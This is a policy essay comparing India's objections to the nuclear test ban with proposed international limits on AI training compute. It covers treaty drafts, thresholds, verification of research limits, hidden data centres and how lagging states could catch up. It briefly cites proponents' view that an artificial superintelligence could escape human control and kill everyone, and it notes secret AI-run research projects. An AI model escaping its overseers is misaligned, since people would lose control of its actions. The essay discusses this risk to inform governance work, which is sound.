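If China did test in 2020, it probably learned only a little. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that China could not develop a new warhead using explosions small enough to hide, which it estimated at one or two kilotons at most. Such explosions might still help China validate parts of its computer codes. The larger effect would be political, because a secret test would mean that at least one leading nuclear state had kept an advantage the treaty was supposed to take from everyone.

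Governments could reduce these suspicions by letting each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, to confirm that no chain reaction takes place. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, proposed in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China do this. In October 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired that February without a replacement.

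### The loophole and the freeze after thirty years

The record since 1996 supports only part of the loophole objection, which was that experienced states could improve their weapons without explosions and others could not. The United States and France did improve theirs, but the best-documented gains came from cases, fuzes and guidance, which India's wording would have left legal and which less experienced states can work on too. Test data does give the experienced states an advantage with the nuclear explosive itself, but they have mostly used that data to keep and adapt the explosives they already had. France's new warheads are the clearest exception, and France had prepared them with tests.

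The record since 1996 supports more of the freeze objection, at least for warhead designs. States that had a proven hydrogen bomb in 1996 still have one, and no other state has gained one through laboratory work. This point was central to the American debate of 2025. The specialists in Losey (2025), in *Experts*, opposed new American tests because other countries would follow and could then catch up. They defended the moratorium because it preserves a lead, which is the reason India had given for refusing the treaty.

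Ghose was wrong to say that a ban would freeze the status of "all countries". China has narrowed the gap in warhead numbers, and North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states by ignoring the ban. The United States and Russia have each dismantled most of the warheads they had in 1996. But India wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit to a date for giving up their remaining warheads in return for its accepting the freeze, and they have never done so.

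## 2023 to 2026: proposed limits on AI training and the answers of states behind the leaders

In 1996 India was responding to a treaty that governments were about to sign. International limits on AI training are much further from adoption. In April 2026 proposals of this kind were still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

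Researchers and campaigners have nevertheless written several detailed plans, some as complete treaty texts. Most of the plans are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which their proponents think could escape human control and kill everyone. The plans base their limits on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because it is fairly easy to count and because, before training a model, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do.

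### The compute cap of 2023

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It proposed banning AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10²¹. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), credits the draft to Miotti and Akash Wasil and gives only the 10²¹ figure.

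The ban covered possession and use as well as development. If it had been in force in 2024, Meta could not have kept Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 38 times the permitted computation. This comes close to what India wanted from the nuclear powers, because the leaders would have had to give up models they already had, though they would still have kept their chips, data and engineers.

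The draft did not restrict research. Miotti expected better algorithms to make dangerous systems cheaper to train, and wanted the member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. A new international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

The draft offered lagging states a promise to "collaborate in good-faith" on spreading the benefits of AI, with no amounts or dates. Another article committed members to negotiate "effective measures" to end an AI arms race. Miotti took some of his principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this article closely follows the disarmament clause that India dismissed in 1968 as an obligation with no sanction behind it.

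### The agreement of 2025

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would follow these rules on training:

| Computation | Rule |
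|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | Legal without notice or approval |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal only if American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a run in the middle range, a government would have to submit all the code and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse permission.

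To make these rules enforceable, members would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities under inspection within 120 days. "Large" means more than sixteen H100s, which are common AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to carry out 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group of chips small enough to go unmonitored could not easily break the cap.

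The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training a model across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it necessary, because developers who cannot use more computing power can still improve their algorithms.

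India reasoned the same way in its loophole objection, and the 2025 draft adopts the same remedy, a wider ban.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, at first with only two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the head of a technical body that sets the detailed rules, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The council could admit other powerful states later.

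### What the other plans would ban

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI by international agreement. Four set thresholds: the 2025 agreement, a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The other four deal mainly with verification. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 draft.

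| Plan | Bans training runs above | Licenses, regulates or monitors runs from | Separate rule on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | not given | none |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | bans runs above 10²³ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence for changes that increase capability |
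| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | none |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Training Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal under the first three plans but allowed with a licence under the last two. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit processing speed, measured in operations per second.

A plan that limits only large training runs is most open to India's loophole objection, and some supporters of a cap accept this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a simple cap on training compute and expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under it, even if the cap is lower than the amount developers commonly use.

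The 2025 draft closes more of these routes but leaves some open. It treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP a run. It does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a developer might improve an old model in stages. Inspectors must approve any run above 10²² FLOP and could prevent this if they noticed and refused. Better prompting also falls outside the draft's list of restricted training methods, because it does not change a model's parameters.

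### What happens to models that already exist

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 2025 draft, the owners of these models could keep running them and selling access. Scher and colleagues thought it impractical to take the models away because many developers had already published the parameters for anyone to download.

Under the draft, a newcomer could not train an equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta could keep that model and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP at a time. Members would also need the owner's permission to access another member's model. States with a proven hydrogen bomb had a similar advantage under the test ban.

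The inequality is smaller than it was for nuclear weapons because some AI models are published. A government that missed its chance to train a large model could download Llama 3.1 405B, whereas nobody published a tested hydrogen bomb design. But that government would lack the models that companies keep private.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but it would keep the lead it had when the agreement took effect, at least in models that other countries could not copy.

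The rules on chips would preserve another gap. Members could buy AI chips fairly freely, but they would need both the United States and China to agree before they could buy the machines that make them. The council could also limit the world's yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. A country without a chip industry would find it very hard to build one. China would have a veto, but the rules would also put it at a disadvantage, because it is still developing its own supply of advanced chips and the draft bans research into making better ones.

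### When the limits would end

India objected that a test ban with no date for disarmament would freeze the technological gap, and the 2025 draft has no end date either. Scher and colleagues want it to last until superintelligence is safe to build, which they think could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, but leave the details to governments.

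All members would meet every three years to review the agreement. They could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council would not have to accept them. Any amendment the council agreed on would bind every member.

None of the treaties Finke examined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate, sets out conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when the signatories could safely raise the cap. He warns that with a simple expiry date, developers who expected the cap to disappear could spend the last months preparing to race, and the companies with most to gain could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

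An end date for an AI cap would also help a follower less than the disarmament date India wanted, which would have put everyone in the same position. When the cap expired, the leaders could start training larger models again, probably with more chips and better-trained staff than anyone else. The gap would remain, so a follower would also need help to catch up before the cap expired, or a rule like Miotti's that made the leaders give up their largest models.

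Finke's advice on withdrawal shows how a plan for safety can also protect a lead. He considers a case in which China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement, some less capable states have not, and one of those states obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. Finke recommends letting signatories leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest such construction has taken, so that they have time to stay ahead. He does not name India, but India is not in NATO and would be outside such an agreement.

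### What followers would receive, and whose consent counts

The 2025 draft offers members access to AI chips and the right to run existing models on them under inspection. Scher and colleagues also mention attracting members with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and they describe a possible earlier stage in which states pool some resources. The draft does not commit the leading states to supply a specific amount of computing power, money or training.

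Supporters of a cap on AI training would argue that every country gains the main benefit, which is protection from a superintelligence that nobody controls. This is a better argument than the nuclear powers could offer India. Freezing the nuclear balance left India exposed to China's hydrogen bombs, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. But a government that doubts that the danger is real, or that a cap would reduce it, will see mainly the restrictions.

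The AI drafts avoid the kind of veto that the CTBT gave India. Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, and the 2025 draft gives the decisive votes to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join because those two have so much influence, and suggest economic sanctions if persuasion fails.

The 2025 draft would put much more pressure on a state that refused to join than the CTBT's entry-into-force clause put on India. It would deny AI chips to non-members and allow members to use cyberattacks or military strikes, normally as a last resort, against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. A state that did the equivalent of India's 1998 nuclear tests, which brought sanctions, might have its data centres bombed. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips,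 and it could still be attacked if it later broke the limits.

Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from acquiring nuclear weapons outside it. If the danger is as great as they believe, an agreement that lets states opt out would not work. But removing that option makes the agreement's unequal terms harder to justify, because a state behind the leaders cannot avoid them by refusing to sign.

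### Test bans as precedents

Scher and colleagues use earlier test-ban treaties to show that governments have accepted similar rules. They cite the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical cap. They also cite the 1963 treaty, which exempted underground tests, as a precedent for starting with the rules that governments can enforce.

These precedents support the claim that such treaties are politically possible, which is all they are meant to show. But both treaties left the leading powers free to keep improving their weapons, and a cap on large training runs without limits on research would follow that example fairly closely. The plan in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that comes closest to what India complained about is Haydn Belfield's. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an American-led partnership of allies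 to develop frontier AI.

### Whether anyone could check a limit on research

In August 1996 John Holum rejected a ban on weapons calculations partly because nobody could verify it. A limit on AI research would be similarly hard to verify, since much of the work consists of thinking, writing code and running small experiments.

Aaron Scher, first author of the 2025 draft, took up the problem in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 measures that could help. Eight deal with secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Twelve apply to known AI organisations, which might have to admit resident auditors or let an AI system screen their code. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep methods and capable models from spreading.

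Evidence about small experiments supports Holum's view. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small, and the 2025 draft leaves groups of up to sixteen chips unmonitored anyway.

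An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model, so researchers have to test it at a larger scale. If it works, a developer needs many more chips to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors at a declared data centre could check the training code for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. A developer would therefore find it hard to use a secret discovery without being caught, even though the discovery itself would be hard to detect.

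Under the CTBT, a weapons laboratory can use the results of a simulation in production without an inspection. But an AI laboratory under the 2025 draft would need a large, inspected cluster of chips to use its results, unless it had a hidden cluster.

Hidden data centres are therefore the most serious problem, and they threaten the cap on training as well as the limits on research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At the speed assumed in the 2025 draft, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days.

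Inspectors would have to find such a facility by other means, mainly by tracing chips to their buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. About a thousand of those chips would be enough for the twelve-day run. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them.

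AI systems that can do research make verification even harder. A secret project run mainly by AI needs little more than chips and a capable model, so it has fewer human researchers who might expose it. The 2025 draft assumed that the models of August 2025 were too weak for this to matter much. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when an agreement took effect. The owners of the best existing models would then have an advantage in secret research, which gives states behind the leaders another reason to care who keeps those models.

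Making the research a crime would discourage most people even if inspectors could not find every violation. Scher's informal guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He is uncertain how well governments could verify the limits.

Holum's point therefore holds for a few researchers with a few chips, but it is weaker for a company that wants to turn their ideas into a frontier model. The checks that account for this difference are very intrusive, however. The 2025 draft would have American and Chinese officials interview other countries' researchers and place auditors inside organisations they consider risky.

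### What China has objected to

Finke estimates that China's best AI models are about seven months behind those of the United States but ahead of every other country's. China's government has complained about attempts to hold the country back, but its complaints have mostly not been about a training cap.

Export controls are rules by which one country stops others from buying its technology, such as American limits on the sale of AI chips to China. The country that imposes them does not have to obey them. A training cap would apply the same limit to every country that joined, but countries behind the leaders could object that an equal rule had unequal effects, as India did with the test ban. A state could consistently oppose export controls and support a cap, or the reverse.

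In June 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" and called for a "non-discriminatory" environment for developing it, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Mao also promoted China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that China strongly opposed technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). A blockade keeps technology from someone, so this objection fits export controls much better than a shared limit.

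China came closest to discussing limits in September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called on AI companies over one weekend to slow frontier development. Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. On 14 September, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

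Guo did not mention a training cap or claim that a slowdown would lock in an American lead. Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a warning about China, and Guo may have been answering the warning. The research firm Omdia, however, believes that China sees the American calls as an attempt to secure an advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a short summary of a Guardian report. If Omdia is right, China's leaders privately hold a view much like the one India stated openly in 1996.

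The 2025 draft would combine a cap on training with a ban on selling chips to countries that stay out, two issues that Chinese officials have so far kept apart. China could use its seat on the Executive Council to protect itself, but smaller states would face both restrictions without a veto.

### What India and other developing countries have asked for

India's recent statements on AI are mainly about access and participation. On 7 July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, addressed the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He said that countries of the Global South must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could participate meaningfully in governing AI, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He wanted the discussion held at the United Nations, and warned against letting technology "outrun diplomacy".

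Singh supported human oversight and measures against misuse. He presented India's policy as inclusive growth that does not stifle innovation, as *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) also reports. His preference for the United Nations would fit badly with the 2025 draft, in which two countries make the main decisions.

In September India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of like-minded Global South countries in New York and told them that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). His warning echoes India's old complaint about nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", but it is not in itself an objection to a cap on AI training, because a new divide could also come from other causes, such as high prices, export controls or a lack of engineers.

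None of these Chinese or Indian statements applies India's 1996 argument to a training cap. On this evidence, no government has said publicly that a cap would hold back followers while the leaders advanced by other means. One likely reason is that no government has had to decide whether to agree to one.

India's position has also changed. The test ban threatened nuclear tests that India might soon want to conduct, but India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI. Channel NewsAsia's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports analysts' view that wider use of AI and its consequences are more immediate concerns for India. A high cap would therefore restrict India little at present. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could matter sooner, because Meta used more than that to train even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

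India is still working out its domestic AI policy. On 8 October 2026 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. By 6 December it had not appeared, and the technology ministry cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

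## 2024 to 2026: what leaders and followers could still improve under a training cap

A simple training cap would not limit how many runs a developer carries out or what it learns from them. The 2025 draft agreement would also restrict research and post-training, but several other plans would not.

The table lists the main lawful ways to improve AI under a simple cap.

| Route | Large compute | Existing models | Scarce staff | Whom it favours |
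|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | To test ideas at full scale | Not needed | Yes | Leaders, until others copy them |
| Better data | Moderate | Needed for synthetic data | Some | Followers if the data are public, otherwise leaders |
| Post-training | Moderate | A strong base model | Yes | Owners of strong models |
| Inference compute | Yes, at every use | A capable model | Few | Whoever has the most chips |
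| Distillation | Little | A stronger model to copy | Some | Followers, if they can reach that model |
| AI systems doing AI research | Yes | The best available | Fewer over time | Leaders |

### Better algorithms

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses a factor of about 10, including gains from better data, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. One method compares how much compute different models needed to reach the same score, but developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have few models to compare. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute. By this method, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 244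 million a year.

Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at around 3-fold or 4-fold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things. Some concern the cost of training a model, while the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025), about 3-fold a year, concerns the cost of running one.

An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where those gains came from. The researchers removed recent innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and innovations they knew only from other studies contributed less than another tenfold.

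They then compared two designs at increasing sizes. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation.

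Gundlach and colleagues projected this trend to a run of about 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers, and some from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

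Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the projected trend would have to hold for runs about 100,000 times as large. The study also leaves out post-training and anything invented after 2023.

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a training cap would also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about compute limits in general, including legal ones. Nobody could use a method that helps only above the cap, and researchers might not even discover it, because it could show little benefit in a small experiment. This weakens the loophole objection, since the leaders would gain less from their research than they do now.

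*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. Under a cap, the leader would then accumulate new algorithms it couldn't use, and a follower could catch up in the models that both were allowed to train. But the leader could use those algorithms as soon as the cap ended.

Scale also affects which followers benefit. Large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones, but a cap would give every developer the same maximum training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be finished in twelve days on 1,000 H100 chips, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap proposed, would take about four months on 100,000 of those chips, which would cost about $3 billion. Many governments could afford the smaller set of chips but few could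 afford the larger, so a low cap would treat followers more equally than a high one.

Leaders would still be able to run more experiments than followers. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer with 100,000 H100s could do a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the twelve days that a follower with 1,000 H100s needs for one. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research.

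### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of developers' measured gains come from better training data. An experiment a year later supports this for small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model recipe and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

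The result is encouraging for followers, because anyone can download these data sets. But Patel and Han think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that much research on recipes aims to keep very large runs stable, which their measure of efficiency does not capture.

The leaders' best data are private. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They can also produce synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. A developer with a stronger model can probably produce better synthetic data, so the quality of that data partly depends on which models the developer trained before the cap. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and consider it an open question how far it can replace new text written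 by people.

### Post-training and longer reasoning

OpenAI has shown how much a leader can gain without a larger initial training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came entirely from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was still projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training.

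The years 2024 to 2026 give a fair idea of what to expect from a training cap that exempts post-training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on the size of the initial training run could miss gains made afterward. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts cumulative training compute, but Caputo doubted that this wording clearly covered reasoning models.

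Post-training favours whoever owns a strong base model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another Epoch AI essay, gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training o1, most of it for the base model. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train such a base model from scratch, but OpenAI could keep improving the one it had. Followers could start from a published model such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

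Inference compute favours whoever has the most chips. A model's scores on hard problems tend to rise by roughly the same amount each time it reasons ten times as long, so each further gain takes far more compute than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which add to the cost of every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fast. Followers could therefore soon afford what leaders do today, but leaders could still use more reasoning on the hardest problems. A training cap might even help leaders do this by freeing chips they had used for training.

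### Whether old models would play the part of old test data

The leading nuclear powers kept their test results after they stopped testing, and used them to check their computer codes. AI leaders would likewise keep the large models they trained before a cap. These models would be more useful than test results, because their owners could sell access to them, improve them through post-training and use them to train smaller models.

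Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But the student normally performs below the teacher's level. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but not to exceed them. Going further requires another method, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

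The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for testing. Unlike a weapon designer under the test ban, an AI developer could build a new model below the cap and test it as often as it liked. A follower would not need the leader's records to find out whether its own model could write a working program.

The leaders' records of training runs above the cap would be the closest equivalent to old nuclear test data. They show what methods work at that size and how such runs fail. These records would be most useful for improving the old models and for getting ahead quickly if governments raised the cap.

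Models trained before the cap would also be harder to keep secret than nuclear test data. A company that sells access to a model reveals something about it with every answer, and some companies publish the parameters. A leader could protect its advantage by reserving its strongest model for its own staff, but it would lose the income from selling access.

### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems could take over most AI research, the leaders could use existing models and chips to look for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports some signs of this at OpenAI. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

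Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether such progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, sustained acceleration requires two kinds of improvement. AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the work left to humans will limit the pace. They must also do more research per chip, or a fixed supply of chips will be spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has a "return", which is above 1 if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles what that improvement contributes. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1.

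Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip. The research figure is barely above the threshold and could plausibly lie between 0.45 and 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations.

The model includes the chips that run AI researchers, which a training cap would not restrict. It omits the chips that developers need for experiments and for training new models. A cap would add a constraint on those uses, so the chance of acceleration might be lower than 49 per cent. Other evidence is mixed. In a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers could struggle to divide up and recombine their work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow automated progress but not stop it.

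Of all the permitted routes, this one best supports a follower who makes India's argument. The leader would start with a better model and more chips to run it on, and each improvement could help produce the next. A follower could use a published model in the same way but would run fewer copies. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that these gains were not yet decisive but could soon widen the gap, even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

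### How followers catch up

Followers can use some of what others have discovered. Epoch AI considers what companies can do when a rival has ten times their computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

Followers could copy published methods or work out unpublished ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. But leaders also read what followers publish, so copying helps both sides.

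Leaders and followers can also hire each other's researchers, though the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even so, one experienced researcher can teach a follower a good deal about what works and what to avoid.

Distillation helps followers most. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72 per cent for R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which would close much, but not all, of a tenfold gap in computing power.

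This route depends on access to the stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and American companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). Followers can avoid the dispute by learning from models whose owners allow it. Many of those models are Chinese. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all Chinese and had downloadable parameters, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). However, OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and most Claude users do not go through it.

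Together, these routes may have a large effect. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a two-month halving time for the compute that developers need to match an ability someone else has already reached. That is much faster than most estimates of general progress in algorithms.

A cap could make the leaders more secretive. As long as they can train larger models than their rivals, they lose relatively little by publishing an algorithm, because a rival with fewer chips can make less use of it. If every training run had the same maximum size, better algorithms would be one of the few advantages left, and companies would have more reason to keep them secret. India and other followers would therefore need guaranteed access to models or methods as well as an equal cap.

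### What export controls show

American limits on chip sales to China are an imperfect test of how well a follower can keep up. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, or seven on average. Models with downloadable parameters have also lagged by a roughly constant amount. Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with far less computing power, but they have not overtaken it.

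Copying may explain why China has stayed close, but Epoch AI prefers another explanation, that the gap in ability has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has too. Followers would have some hope under a training cap in either case. If copying kept China close, it could continue to do so, and if computing power determined the gap, equal limits on training should narrow it. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, was less optimistic and said the gap might be widening.

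Export controls are only loosely comparable to a cap, however. They let the leader keep training larger models that the follower can learn from, whereas a cap would leave fewer new models to copy. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and bought Chinese-made ones, so the controls have not held them to a fixed amount of compute. China has many more AI researchers and chips than most followers, so its record is a poor guide to how India or a smaller country would fare.

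### A worked example

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute":

E = C × A

C is the compute used in a training run, and A is efficiency. In this example, a cap gives a leader and two followers the same C, and all three start with A = 1. The leader's A then triples every year. One follower copies each improvement after six months. The other cannot copy, and its own research only doubles its A each year. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

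| Years under the cap | Leader's A | A of a follower who copies | Leader's advantage | A of a follower who cannot copy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 1.7 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 140 | 1.7 | 32 | 7.6 |

With copying, the leader's advantage settles at a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.7, because the follower is always half a year behind. Without copying, the advantage grows by 50% each year and reaches a factor of ten after nearly six years. In this example, how quickly the follower can copy matters more than how quickly the leader improves. Even if the leader's efficiency grew tenfold a year, a follower six months behind would face a steady disadvantage of only a factor of 3.2.

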